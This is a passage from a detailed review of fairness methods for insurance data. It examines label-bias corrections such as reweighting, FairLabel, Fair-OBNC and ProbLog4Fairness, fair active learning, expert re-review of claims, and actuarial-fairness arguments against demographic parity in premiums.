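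Jiang and Nachum prove that training with the correct weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that some kinds of people count for more than their actual numbers. With a flexible enough model and enough data, this distortion disappears, though possibly very slowly. In their 2019 preprint, they bound the remaining error by a multiple of n^(−1/(4+2D)), where n is the number of records and D the number of characteristics. With ten characteristics, halving the bound takes about 17 million times as many records. It takes fewer if the data really vary in fewer dimensions, for example 256 times as many with two dimensions.

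On the census income data, the method reduced the parity violation from 0.117 to 0.004 and raised the error rate from 14.2% to 16.5%. On data about crime in US communities, it reduced the violation from 0.421 to 0.011 but raised the error rate from 11.6% to 30.1%. Both error rates count disagreements with the recorded labels, which the method assumes to be wrong, so neither shows whether the repair worked.

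A test on images of handwritten digits is more informative because the true labels are known. Jiang and Nachum changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". A model trained on the changed labels classified 88.2% of test images correctly, compared with 96.2% for the weighted model and 97.9% for a model trained on the true labels. Weighting recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the method used the fact that a tenth of the digits should be twos. An insurer would likewise need to know the true rate of fraud or of good risks in each group.

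### Relabelling by model disagreement

Later methods were designed to change labels more selectively. Sengamedu and Pham (2023), in *FAIRLABEL*, assume that bias has favoured the majority group. Their method first trains a model only on the majority and applies it to the minority. If the model predicts a favourable label for a minority record that has an unfavourable one, the method changes the label. An optional second stage does the reverse, training on the minority and withdrawing favourable labels from the majority.

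Sengamedu and Pham tested FairLabel on artificial data into which they had injected bias at a rate of 20%. It corrected 86.7% of the biased labels, compared with 71.9% for a model trained on both groups together. It also changed more labels that were already correct, so some people in the minority wrongly received a favourable label.

The basic rule depends on how the majority's decision-makers would have treated someone with these characteristics. This is a weaker assumption than parity because it allows the groups to have different outcomes if their characteristics differ. But Sengamedu and Pham also suggest tuning the cut-off for changing a label until the groups' favourable rates are about equal, which brings back the parity assumption. On real data, they report that the minority's favourable rate divided by the majority's rose from 0.31 to 0.67 for women in the census income data. In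 COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending in the United States, the ratio rose from 0.62 to 1.16 for Black defendants, which left them with a higher favourable rate than the majority. Neither dataset has true labels, so nobody can tell which of these changes were corrections.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2024), in *Fair-OBNC*, tested relabelling on fraud, the use closest to insurance. Their method trains many models on the recorded labels, without the protected attribute. It then lists the records where most models disagree with the label, starting with the largest margin. If 90 of 100 models vote against a label and 10 vote for it, the margin is (90 − 10) / 100 = 0.8. Fair-OBNC goes down the list and changes a label only if that narrows the gap between the groups. It stops when the gap is small enough, when it has changed a set maximum share of the labels, or when the margins become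 too small. Unlike massaging, it cannot change a label that most of the models support.

The test data describe applications to open bank accounts. About 1% are fraudulent, and roughly half come from applicants aged 50 or over. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues shuffled the ages so that age had no connection with fraud, then falsely labelled some of the older applicants' honest applications as fraud. The table shows the results when they mislabelled 20% of these applications, averaged over 50 settings of each method. The first row follows from the design of the experiment. OBNC, the earlier correction method on which Fair-OBNC builds, ignores the gap between groups.

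| Labels after repair | Honest older applicants marked as fraud | Honest younger applicants marked as fraud | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 20% | 0% | about 90% |
| OBNC | 16.9% | 19.0% | 81.3% |
| Massaging | 10.2% | 10.1% | 89.9% |
| Fair-OBNC | 11.3% | 3.8% | 92.4% |

Massaging equalised the groups by clearing half of the falsely accused older applicants and falsely accusing a similar number of younger ones. The share of correct labels was no higher than before. This is again the problem of the common level, because massaging brought the labelled fraud rate to about 11% in both groups when the true rate was 1%. Fair-OBNC did better, but it too left most of the false accusations in place and added some new ones. It also cleared 24% of the older applicants who had committed fraud, compared with 6% for massaging.

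Models trained on the repaired labels then scored new applications, and those with the top 1% of scores were flagged as fraud. After massaging, every flagged applicant was from the younger group, so the repair had reversed the discrimination. Fair-OBNC raised the parity ratio (the lower group's flag rate divided by the higher group's) by 150% on average, compared with training on the spoiled labels. A rise of that size would take a ratio from 0.2 to 0.5, so it doesn't necessarily mean the groups reached parity. The models also became slightly worse at catching fraud. A simpler method that resamples the data to equalise the groups' fraud rates did about as well on parity.

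### Writing down how the bias arose

More recent work drops parity as the target. In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) ask the user to state how the records became biased. The user writes this in ProbLog, a programming language for rules that hold with some probability. In one of their examples, applicants who can repay a loan get it, except that lenders turn away 10% of such applicants from poor neighbourhoods.

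For fraud, let h(x) be the true probability that a claim with characteristics x is fraudulent. If investigators miss a share m of the frauds in a group and wrongly flag a share f of its honest claims, the probability of a recorded flag is

h(x) · (1 − m) + (1 − h(x)) · f.

A neural network estimates h(x), and the program converts the estimate into a prediction of the recorded flag. Training compares that prediction with the record and adjusts the network. Afterwards the insurer discards the program and uses h(x) alone. Suppose investigators catch every fraud but also flag 10% of honest claims in group B. If the network estimates a 6% chance of fraud for a claim in B, the program predicts a flag with probability 6% + 94% × 10% = 15.4%. If 15.4% of similar claims in B carry a flag, the prediction matches the observed rate, so training does not raise the estimate above 6%.

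Kehrenberg and colleagues used a similar layer of unobserved labels, but they derived the error rates from a target such as equal acceptance. Adriaensen and colleagues start from the error rates instead, so the true rates can come out equal or unequal. They tested their method on artificial data in which the groups truly differed and the labels exaggerated the difference. It removed approximately the exaggerated part and kept the rest. Massaging and a method that imposes parity on a finished model's predictions both pushed the whole difference towards zero.

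Another test of ProbLog4Fairness used records of 856 students. Each record had a true label, which was whether the student had passed an exam, and a biased label, which was a guess by annotators whom other researchers had primed to underrate male students. ProbLog4Fairness predicted the true labels better than massaging and the other corrections did, but those methods looked better when scored against the biased labels. Anyone who checks a repair against the original records, as an insurer normally would, could therefore pick the wrong method.

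The comparison somewhat favors ProbLog4Fairness, because it was given error rates estimated from the true labels, which massaging does not use. The method cannot find those rates by itself, because a flag rate of 15.4% is equally consistent with 6% fraud and many false accusations or with 15.4% fraud and no false accusations. Adriaensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no unique best answer if the program has to learn the error rates together with the classifier.

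The rates must therefore come from outside research or from a sample with both recorded and true labels, which an insurer might get by having experts judge some records again. Adriaensen and colleagues calculate that a sample of 184 people from the disadvantaged group whose true label is favourable is enough to estimate how often such people are wrongly given an unfavourable one, to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Their results change little when the assumed rate is slightly off. For fraud, however, 10 points is a wide margin. To estimate a false-flag rate of a few percent to within 2 points, by the same formula, an insurer would need about 4,600 honest claims. Estimating the share of frauds that investigators miss is harder. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, an insurer would have to thoroughly investigate about 18,400 randomly chosen claims to find 184 frauds.

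### The assumption inside the repair

Except for ProbLog4Fairness and the basic version of FairLabel, these methods use the gap between the groups to set the number of labels to change or the size of the weights. They treat the whole gap as error, as the case for parity does, and correcting the records instead of the predictions adds no evidence that it is.

Kamiran and Calders give the example of a survey in which different interviewers visit different hospitals and one of them is quick to diagnose anxiety. They write that removing the differences between hospitals means assuming that they come from the interviewers and not from the patients. An insurer could defend that assumption for two claims offices that receive similar claims, and could test it by sending the same files to both. The assumption is much harder to defend for men and women, or for two ethnic groups, without evidence about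 how the records were produced.

Some gaps appear in accurate records because past injustice changed the real outcomes, as with the redlined house. The online textbook chapter *Pre-processing Algorithms* describes relabelling as an attempt to mitigate historical bias, but in these cases relabelling would make an accurate record inaccurate. An insurer might still want to charge the owner of such a house less. If it did so by changing the label, it would be recording a subsidy as a correction.

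Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders object in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* that earlier methods removed the whole gap, including the part that other characteristics, such as education, could explain. If more men than women have had two or more accidents, Kamiran and Calders find it acceptable for a car insurance broker to refuse more men for that reason. Suppose past accidents explain 12 of the 20 points between groups A and B in the underwriting example. The unexplained gap is then 8 points, so massaging needs four swaps instead of ten and leaves 46 acceptances in A and 34 in B.

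This is a sensible refinement, but it depends on whether another record can be trusted. If the police wrongly blamed B's drivers, then "past accidents" is biased too, and the insurer would be using it to justify another biased record.

### The people whose records change

A correction of the right size may still be applied to the wrong people. Preferential sampling assumes that people near the decision boundary are more likely to have suffered or gained from discrimination, and massaging selects people in a similar way. This assumption is plausible when an underwriter's prejudice decides borderline cases, but bias can take other forms.

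Suppose an underwriter refused every applicant from B in one postcode, however good their applications were. A model trained on those decisions learns that the combination of group and postcode predicts refusal, and gives these applicants low scores. Massaging promotes the refused applicants with the highest scores, so it will choose people from other postcodes. The more systematic the discrimination, the better the model learns it and the less likely massaging is to correct the victims' labels. Fair-OBNC has a similar weakness. Leaving the protected attribute out of its models helps, but Oliveira e Silva and colleagues concede that this may not be enough when other characteristics reveal it. In their experiment, they placed the errors at random among older applicants' records, which is the easiest case for a method that detects labels inconsistent with the rest.

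Repairing labels is also harder for small groups. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning*, point out that a model may have little confidence in a correct label simply because it has seen few similar people. Methods that treat low confidence as a sign of error will then discard or change good records from the group they are meant to help. Zhang and colleagues train a separate model on each group and use both models to decide which records to drop, with a more lenient threshold for doubtful ones.

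They compared this with Jiang and Nachum's weighting after changing 40% of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels in COMPAS to unfavourable. Their own method misclassified 30% of test cases and the weighting 41%. But the weighting left a much smaller gap between the groups in the share of favourable cases correctly identified (0.04 against 0.16), so the choice depends on how many extra errors are acceptable for a smaller gap.

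### Fraud flags and money already paid

All the experiments above use categorical labels. A fraud flag is an opinion about a claim, and an insurer can withdraw it if it decides the opinion was wrong. The same is largely true of an underwriting decision. Jiang and Nachum warn that changing even these labels may cause legal trouble, because it can look like training on falsified data, and they present weighting as safer.

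Claim payments are different because, even if the police wrongly blamed B's drivers, the insurer will keep paying those claims while the false blame continues. If the groups were the same size and the insurer corrected B's average cost from 500 euros to 400, the same as A's, it would charge an average of 400 euros per driver and pay out 450. Adding 50 euros to every premium would cover the difference, but the average premium would then be 450 euros in both groups, the same as under parity. The repair would still matter within group B, where the city's drivers would no longer pay more than the others.

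Claim amounts also cannot be flipped the way yes/no labels can. If handlers paid B's claims at 5,000 euros when they should have paid 6,000, exchanging labels between the groups will not restore the missing 1,000. Giving more weight to B's larger claims could raise the average to 6,000, but only if the insurer already knew that 6,000 was the right figure. To find out, someone would have to reassess a sample of the losses. In some uses the insurer can replace the label, for example by predicting patients' medical need instead of their spending, but it cannot do that for the pure premium.

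## Choosing which insurance records to label or relabel

Having experts judge claims again is slow and expensive, so an insurer has to choose a small share of its records for them to review. Active learning is a family of methods for making that choice. The insurer trains a model on a few labelled records, uses it to select the record whose label would be most useful, gets that label from an expert, and retrains the model. The alternative, passive learning, selects records at random.

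Elie and colleagues reviewed these methods for actuaries and added demographic parity to them. They advise relabelling uncertain records, but they only ran experiments on labelling records for the first time.

### Selecting uncertain records

The most common approach is to choose the record whose label the model finds hardest to predict. With two classes, this is the record with a predicted probability closest to 50%. With more classes, Elie and colleagues recommend Shannon entropy,

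H = −Σ p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the model's probability for class k. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. Suppose a model gives one driver probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% for the low, middle and high risk classes, and gives another driver 50%, 25% and 25%. The highest probability is 50% for both drivers, so a rule that looks only at the likeliest class treats them as equally uncertain. Their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04 (using natural logarithms), so an entropy rule selects the second driver.

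Elie and colleagues also tested other selection rules. Query-by-bagging trains several models on random resamples of the labelled data and selects the record for which their predictions differ most. Expected gradient length selects the record whose label is likely to change the model's parameters most. Information density multiplies uncertainty by the record's average similarity to the others, because labelling an outlier can do little to improve predictions for ordinary customers, even when the outlier's own prediction is very uncertain.

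Active learning can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In one test, models used about 5,000 customer comments from Société Générale Insurance to predict whether each customer had given a high or low rating. Most of the active methods reached an F1-score of 0.84 with 400 labels, while random selection needed 2,000. (The F1-score combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds.) The advantage shrank as one class became rarer, and Elie and colleagues cite earlier work in which active learning could be inefficient on heavily imbalanced data. This is a problem for fraud detection, where perhaps 1% of claims are fraudulent.

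Early choices can also be poor, because a model trained on few records gives unreliable probabilities. One solution is to start with records that represent the whole portfolio and switch to uncertain ones later. Elie and colleagues also recommend setting aside a random sample for testing before active selection begins. The selected records are unusually difficult, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to accuracy on the insurer's other customers.

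### Adding parity to the selection

An earlier method was already called *fair active learning*. Anahideh, Asudeh and Thirumuruganathan proposed it in *Fair Active Learning* (2020) to select records for both accuracy and demographic parity. It scores each record on its entropy and on how much its label is expected to improve fairness, and the user sets the weight of each score.

Elie and colleagues instead put the parity correction inside the uncertainty measure. They use the group-specific shifts described earlier, which adjust a finished classifier's scores so that each class is equally common in both groups. The algorithm repeats these steps:

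1. Fit an ordinary model to the labelled records.
2. Compute parity-adjusted scores for the unlabelled records.
3. Select the record that is most uncertain under the adjusted scores.
4. Get its label from an expert and move the record to the training set.

The procedure stops when the labelling budget runs out or the results stop improving. It works with any model that outputs probabilities, and other selection rules can replace entropy in step 3.

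Suppose a fraud model flags too many claims in group B, and parity requires a cut-off of 70% in B and 30% in A. Ordinary entropy sampling selects claims with a fraud probability near 50% in both groups. The fair version selects claims near 70% in B and 30% in A, because the adjusted scores for "fraud" and "honest" are equal there. The new labels therefore help most with decisions on claims near the parity cut-offs. They probably help the ordinary model less, since it was already fairly confident about those claims.

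The procedure produces two classifiers. The base model is an ordinary model trained on the selected records, and the fair classifier applies the parity shifts to the base model's scores. Elie and colleagues argue that the base model should also be fair because its training data are fairer, but only the fair classifier has a theoretical guarantee of parity.

The shifts come from the unlabelled pool, which shrinks and becomes less typical of the portfolio as experts label the uncertain records. An insurer could avoid this problem by fitting the shifts on a separate random sample. It would also need to check which variables the selection rule uses. *FairBED* (2026), a paper on fairness in experimental design, warns that leaving proxies out of the final model is not enough if the data-collection rule still uses them.

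### The artificial test

Elie and colleagues first tried the algorithm on 2,000 artificial points, 1,000 in each of two overlapping classes. They assigned each point to one of two groups, putting 90% of class 0 and 10% of class 1 in the same group. They used a logistic regression to predict the class, adding three new labels in each of 20 rounds.

| Selection of records | Classifier | Accuracy | Unfairness |
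|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Base model | 0.866 | 0.772 |
| Entropy | Base model | 0.903 | 0.95 |
| Fair entropy | Base model | 0.815 | 0.601 |
| Fair entropy | Fair classifier | 0.622 | 0.093 |

Entropy sampling improved accuracy but made the model less fair than random sampling did. A rule that used only group membership would be right 90% of the time in this design, with a parity gap of 1. The entropy-trained model was only slightly more accurate than this rule, so it may have learned little beyond group membership.

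Fair entropy sampling reduced the base model's unfairness to 0.601, which is still far from parity, and made it less accurate than random sampling did. The fair version of query-by-bagging is more plausibly an improvement, since it matched random sampling's accuracy of 0.866 with slightly lower unfairness (0.738 against 0.772). Information density, which has no fairness adjustment, reduced unfairness to 0.726 at an accuracy of 0.86. The paper gives no result for the fair classifier with randomly selected records, so this test cannot show whether fair selection improves that classifier.

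Other studies differ on whether active learning makes models less fair. *ReSGrAL*, a study of fairness-sensitive active learning, found that it can generally increase unfairness beyond the bias already in the data. Elie and colleagues cite *Can Active Learning Preemptively Mitigate Fairness Issues?* (2021) as evidence that it can reduce unfairness in neural networks. But that study used artificial data designed to exclude labelling errors, so it is weak evidence about an insurer with biased records. In *Fair Active Learning in Low-Data Regimes* (2024), Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues object that earlier fairness methods typically either need large labelled datasets, which defeats the purpose of saving labels, or miss their fairness target.

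The unfairness column needs some caution because, for this test, the paper defines unfairness differently from the parity gap. For each class, it finds the share of correct predictions that comes from each group and takes the difference between those shares. The reported unfairness is the larger of the two classes' differences. A perfect classifier would score 0.8 on this measure, because 900 of the 1,000 correct predictions in each class would come from one group.

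The published figures do not fit that definition. Under it, a classifier with a score of 0.093 could classify at most 22% of the points correctly, but the table reports an accuracy of 62%. The column probably shows the ordinary parity gap, since all the rows are arithmetically possible under that reading.

### Why accuracy falls to about 0.6

The fair classifier's accuracy is low mostly because of how Elie and colleagues built the data. Each group has about 1,000 points. Class 1 makes up 10% of one group and 90% of the other, and exact parity requires a classifier to predict class 1 equally often in both.

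Suppose a classifier is given every true class but has to predict class 1 for 500 points in each of two groups. The first group has only 100 points in class 1, so 400 of those predictions are wrong. The second group has 900, so the classifier must put 400 of them in class 0. That makes 800 errors in 2,000 predictions, an accuracy of 0.60.

Changing the common rate does not reduce the total number of errors. At 30%, the classifier makes 200 errors in the first group and 600 in the second. The total is the same at any rate from 10% to 90% and higher outside that range. Exact parity therefore limits accuracy on these labels to at most 0.60, regardless of the model or which records are selected.

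If the classifier is allowed to predict class 1 more often in the second group, the cap rises to 0.60 + gap/2, for gaps up to 0.8. At the reported gap of 0.093, the cap is about 0.65, so the fair classifier's 0.622 is close to the best possible result.

For two groups of equal size, the general cap under exact parity is

1 − (difference in base rates)/2,

where a base rate is the share of a group with a given label. The artificial difference of 80 percentage points is much larger than most differences an insurer would see. In the French motor data discussed earlier, men's and women's yearly claim rates differed by less than one percentage point. With equal groups, that difference would lower the cap only to 99.6%. The artificial test is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy an insurer would lose.

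It also does not represent the case in which parity corrects biased labels, because each point's label is its actual class and the groups' true base rates differ. Any disagreement between the fair classifier and a label is therefore a mistake by the classifier. If the labels had been wrong, some of those disagreements could have been corrections.

### The French motor test

The insurance test used a dataset of about 30,000 French motor policies from 2004. The label was whether the policyholder had a garage, and the protected attribute was gender. Elie and colleagues chose garages because they are relevant to the price of cover and because an insurer without this information could get it by the slow process of having someone look up each address on Google Street View. In a separate model of claims, they found that having a private garage was associated with lower predicted risk.

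The researchers hid the garage labels and revealed them in batches of 100. After each batch, they trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They averaged the results over 15 runs with different random starting sets. With the same number of labels, both ordinary and fair entropy sampling gave the base model a higher F1-score than random sampling. Ordinary entropy sampling was about as unfair as random sampling, and fair entropy sampling was fairer than either.

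Here fair selection improved both accuracy and fairness over random selection, which it had not done with entropy on the artificial data. But it did not bring the base model to parity. With the parity correction, the fair classifier had almost no parity gap and a slightly lower F1-score, whether the records came from random or fair entropy sampling.

The base model's fairness advantage also disappeared once all the records in the pool had labels, because every method then had the same training set. Elie and colleagues explain that the algorithm runs out of fair records, and they recommend stopping when unfairness no longer falls.

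So the base model became fairer because its training set left out some of the available records. This approach could suit an insurer that has thousands of unlabelled photographs and can afford to label only a few hundred. It is less attractive for claim costs, because the insurer already has a label for every policy and would have to ignore some of them to get the same benefit.

A garage is also an odd label for studying historical bias. *French Motor Personal Line datasets*, the documentation for the data, lists the possible values as no garage, a collective garage and a private garage. A customer may give the wrong answer, but past discrimination seems unlikely to have distorted this record in the way it can distort a fraud flag. If men and women really have garages at different rates, the fair classifier must be wrong about some customers.

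### Finding labels that are wrong

Neither test examined relabelling. Elie and colleagues did not corrupt any labels and then try to correct them, and every query returned the label already in the data. Their algorithm also removes a record from the pool once it has a label, so no record is labelled twice. An insurer could put old records back in the pool, but the experiments do not show whether that would correct their labels.

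Entropy may also be the wrong way to find errors, because it measures how uncertain the model's prediction is without comparing that prediction with the recorded label. Suppose a handler flagged a claim as fraud and the model gives it a 5% chance of being fraudulent. The claim's entropy is only 0.20, against 0.69 for a claim at 50%, so an expert would see it among the last. Fair-OBNC, the relabelling method that looks for disagreement between models and labels, would rank the same claim among those most likely to be mislabelled.

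Uncertain records may still contain many errors if prejudice mainly affects borderline decisions. But an insurer has to choose between getting a second label for an old record and a first label for a new one. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) presents a method for making this choice when several annotators give imperfect labels. In experiments on image and tabular data, the method produced more accurate classifiers with far fewer annotations than many popular active learning methods. It is closer to what an insurer needs for relabelling, though a second label is less useful if the reviewers share a bias.

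Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, tested what happens when active learning collects biased labels. They used US census data in which the recorded label was whether a person had a high income. To simulate a "true" label, they changed the labels of randomly chosen women from negative to positive until both sexes had the same positive rate. They then ran Anahideh and colleagues' method on the recorded labels, adding one label at a time, up to 200.

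The model was more accurate for women than for men when measured against the recorded labels, and the gap narrowed as the method collected data. But it was less accurate for women when measured against the simulated true labels, and that gap widened. The method was therefore directed at helping the wrong group, and anyone monitoring it with the recorded labels would have thought it was working.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,471 social media posts that annotators had judged for offensive language. For each post, they used the label from the annotator with the largest gap in accuracy between posts in African American English and other posts. Uncertainty sampling looked the fairest of the five selection methods on these labels, but it was the least fair when measured against more carefully produced labels.

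These results do not count directly against Elie and colleagues' algorithm. In the census test, Li and colleagues aimed for equal true positive rates, which depend on the recorded labels. Demographic parity does not depend on them, and it would have been the correct target in that test because the simulated true rates were equal by design. But Elie and colleagues' algorithm still takes its probabilities from a model trained on the recorded labels, so biased labels would affect which records it selects.

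### Asking people to judge again

Relabelling also depends on the second judgement being better than the first. A fraud investigator may have the same training as the original handler and the same suspicions about certain neighbourhoods, and so may repeat the handler's mistake.

Even without group bias, experts often disagree. The Actuary Magazine's *Addressing Insurance Fraud* describes a 2015 exercise in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave cases to 48 underwriters at a large insurer. Executives expected the underwriters' prices to vary by 10%, but they typically varied by 55%. For disability assessment, *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* cites a review of 23 studies from 12 countries that found low to fair reproducibility in experts' judgements of people's capacity to work. Assessments with a structured procedure were more reproducible,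 so an insurer should probably give its reviewers fixed questions instead of asking for a general impression.

The same paper distinguishes reliability, which is how well assessors tell people apart, from agreement, which is how close their actual ratings are. The distinction matters for claim payments because two reviewers could rank a set of losses identically while one values every loss 20% higher. Their ranking would be reliable, but the insurer still would not know what it should have paid.

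Blind review prevents one reviewer from copying another's decision. The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening, where two readers often examine the same images. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used data on about 1.1 million women at 43 centres in England. The second reader was more likely to recall a woman for more tests if they could see that the first reader had done so. Blinding the second reader reduced the odds of recall by about 8%. It also raised the share of recalled women who had cancer from 20.6% to 22.1%, with no clear change in the number of cancers found. The effect is modest, but hiding an earlier fraud flag from a reviewer would cost an insurer very little.

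Double review can remove many more errors if the reviewers err independently. Suppose each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of honest claims. Two independent reviewers would both flag only 1% of honest claims and would disagree about 18%. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes the European standard for screening, in which a third reader settles disagreements. If a third independent reviewer with the same error rate settled the disputed claims, the insurer would wrongly flag 2.8% of honest claims instead of 10%.

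But if all three reviewers wrongly distrust the same people, the rate stays at 10% and there are no disagreements to settle. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) warns that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the observed data alone cannot rule this out. The paper suggests checking the experts' consistent judgements for demographic parity, but accepts that the check is not conclusive. A difference between groups could come from shared bias or from a real difference in the cases.

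Hiding the claimant's name, sex and address from reviewers may reduce shared bias, although other details in the file can still reveal the group. Hiding these details cannot correct evidence that was already biased. If a police officer wrongly blamed a driver from group B in the accident report, a careful reviewer who doesn't know the driver's group may still reach the wrong conclusion. To correct that label, the reviewer would need other evidence, such as photographs, dashcam footage or an independent witness.

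An insurer that has experts review claims to estimate error rates, as ProbLog4Fairness requires, should not use the claims that active learning selects. Those claims are unusually hard to judge, so their error rate may differ greatly from the rate across all claims. A random sample from each group avoids this problem, but the reviewers still need better evidence than the original decision-makers had.

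## The view that premiums should follow expected cost

The traditional actuarial view starts from the risk an insurer takes on when it sells a policy, whereas parity and relabelling start from doubts about the records. On this view, the fair price is the expected cost of that risk. *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness* (Heras, Pradier and Teira, 2024) gives the example of a policy that pays nothing with probability 0.81, 50 euros with probability 0.18 and 100 euros with probability 0.01. Its fair price is 0.18 × 50 + 0.01 × 100 = 10 euros, plus expenses and profit.

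Actuaries call this principle actuarial fairness. Baumann and Loi (2023), in *Fairness and Risk*, write it as

E(Yᵢ) = Dᵢ for every policyholder i,

where Yᵢ is the person's total claims in a year and Dᵢ is the premium. Nobody can observe one person's expected claims, so in practice the aim is what Landes (2015), in *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?*, describes: premiums that match expected losses as closely as possible.

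If premiums follow expected cost, policyholders with equal risks pay equal premiums. Barry and Charpentier (2022), in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance*, trace that rule to a Kansas regulator who used it in 1909 to define rates that were "not unfairly discriminatory". The rule is weaker than actuarial fairness, because charging everyone 450 euros would satisfy it even if their risks differed.

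### Reasons for charging by cost

Boonen and colleagues call risk-based pricing economically essential for solvency. However, an insurer stays solvent if its total premiums cover its total claims. In the earlier example, where drivers cost 400 euros in group A and 500 in group B, a flat price of 450 does that as well as separate prices do. A flat price becomes a problem when insurers compete. If a rival offers A's drivers 420 euros, the first insurer may be left with B's drivers, who pay 450 and cost 500. Barry and Charpentier accept that a single rate would work if insurers did not compete. The solvency argument therefore applies more to an insurer acting alone than to a law that binds all insurers.

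Another reason is that prices can encourage people to reduce their risk. Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz (2014), in *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws*, give this as one of the two purposes of sorting customers by risk. It supports charging more for a powerful car, but not a surcharge for sex or ethnic origin, which nobody can avoid by being careful. Demographic parity does not always remove the incentive to reduce risk. In the earlier barycentre example, when a driver in B reduces their original premium from 510 to 480 euros, their parity premium falls from 460 to 430, so they still save 30 euros. A DPTree does remove the incentive to choose a less powerful car if it cannot split on engine power because men drive more powerful cars.

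The third reason is that people should not have to pay for the risks of others. Wilkie, in *Mutuality and solidarity*, describes private insurance as a pool that people enter by paying according to the best estimate of the risk they bring. Pantin (2025) argues in *Premium Justice* that risk-based prices are also more egalitarian, because they share the benefits of insurance more equally.

In the main example in *Premium Justice*, Charles and David buy health insurance. Charles expects medical costs of $5,000 and would pay up to $6,250 for cover. David expects $3,500 and would pay up to $4,375. At a uniform price of $4,250, Charles gains $2,000 and David gains $125. If each pays his expected cost instead, they gain $1,250 and $875. Separate prices also make the gains more equal for groups A and B if each driver would pay up to 25% more than the expected cost. A flat price of 450 euros gives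 A's drivers a gain of 50 euros and B's drivers 175, while separate prices give them 100 and 125.

Pantin's argument holds only if people with higher expected losses are willing to pay more and a dollar of benefit is worth the same to everyone. It also includes only the gains from the insurance itself. The calculation leaves out the fact that Charles was born with a genetic disease, or that a house stands in a redlined neighbourhood.

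### Baumann and Loi's argument against parity

Baumann and Loi ask which statistical test of fairness suits premiums. They consider only private insurance in which people share the cost of bad luck, but low-risk people do not subsidise high-risk people and the rich do not subsidise the poor. This restriction already counts against parity, because parity between groups with different average risks makes low-risk people subsidise high-risk people. Baumann and Loi use mean parity, which they call independence, but the objections also apply to full demographic parity.

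Supporters of this view also argue from equal treatment. Suppose group A has two low-risk people and one high-risk person, while group B has one low-risk person and two high-risk people. If people with equal risk pay equal premiums, L for low risk and H for high risk, the average premium is (2L + H)/3 in group A and (L + 2H)/3 in group B. These averages are equal only if L = H, which means charging everyone the same.

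An odd exception arises if A also contains one person with a very low risk that nobody in B shares, because the insurer can use that person's premium to balance the averages. With L = 300 and H = 600, this person would have to pay 800 despite being the safest. Baumann and Loi call such pricing deeply unfair. They also think a private insurer cannot charge everyone the same price, since low-risk people would refuse to buy unless the state compelled them. They reject parity because treating equal risks equally is the more established idea of fairness.

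The argument is sound if the labels "low risk" and "high risk" are accurate. If biased records created the difference, people in the two classes may be equal risks, and equal treatment would then require charging them the same premium.

Separation, Baumann and Loi's name for equalised odds, fares worse because it compares people with the same actual claims instead of the same risk. Suppose every driver in group A has an expected cost of 400 euros, every driver in group B has an expected cost of 500, and all of them pay premiums equal to their expected cost. Among drivers who had no accident this year, those in A paid 400 and those in B paid 500, so the premiums fail the test even though each one matched the driver's risk. Baumann and Loi object that people buy insurance so that what they pay will not depend on who turns out to be unlucky. This objection would hold even with perfect records,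 so distrust of the labels adds little to it.

They prefer sufficiency, a version of the predictive parity test described earlier that compares only averages:

E(Y | D = d, A = 0) = E(Y | D = d, A = 1) for every premium d,

where A is now the protected attribute. If men and women both pay $800 a year but the men's expected claims are twice as high, the men get twice as much for their money. Baumann and Loi compare this to a baker who sells men twice as much bread as women for the same price.

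Sufficiency does not guarantee actuarial fairness. Suppose that, in each group, half the drivers paying 500 euros have an expected cost of 300 and the other half 700. The premiums pass the test, but every driver is mispriced. Sufficiency would also allow an insurer to charge both groups double their expected cost. A stricter version, calibration within groups, requires the expected claims at each premium to equal that premium in every group.

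Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026), in *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, adopt the stricter version and show how to meet it. The insurer sorts policies into price bands, compares each group's claims with its premiums in each band, and moves the premiums towards the claims. For small groups, the correction gives more weight to the gap between claims and premiums across the whole band. For example, if a group's claims exceed its premiums by 20 euros, the whole band's claims exceed its premiums by 4 euros, and the group's gap has a weight of 0.75, the correction is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 4 = 16 euros. The insurer repeats this process until the corrections are negligible.

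Calibration and parity cannot both hold in the 400/500 example. Premiums that match recorded claims at every price must average 400 euros in A and 500 in B, but parity requires equal averages.

### The French test and the Swiss audit

Baumann and Loi tested sufficiency on French motor liability data with about 678,000 policies. They used 80% of the policies to fit a model of claim frequency, with inputs such as engine power, fuel, the driver's age and the region, and kept the rest for testing. They compared owners of cars under ten years old with owners of older cars. A model that ignored the car's age did not satisfy sufficiency, to the disadvantage of people with newer cars. Adding the car's age as an input removed the systematic difference and slightly improved the model's fit. Baumann and Loi warn that this fix will not always work.

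Car age is not a protected attribute, so the example demonstrates the method but shows little about discrimination. The fix is also difficult to apply to the attributes that matter most, such as sex. Denuit and colleagues prove that a premium that ignores an attribute can be calibrated in every group only if the attribute adds no information about average claims once the premium is known. If sex does add information, calibrating premiums for both men and women requires charging them differently, which EU law forbids.

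Baumann writes in his doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, that the framework was also used to audit existing insurance products in Switzerland. In his summary of the work, he names no product or protected attribute and reports no result. The audit therefore suggests that insurers can apply the test, but it is not evidence that Swiss premiums pass it.

### Which risks people should bear alone

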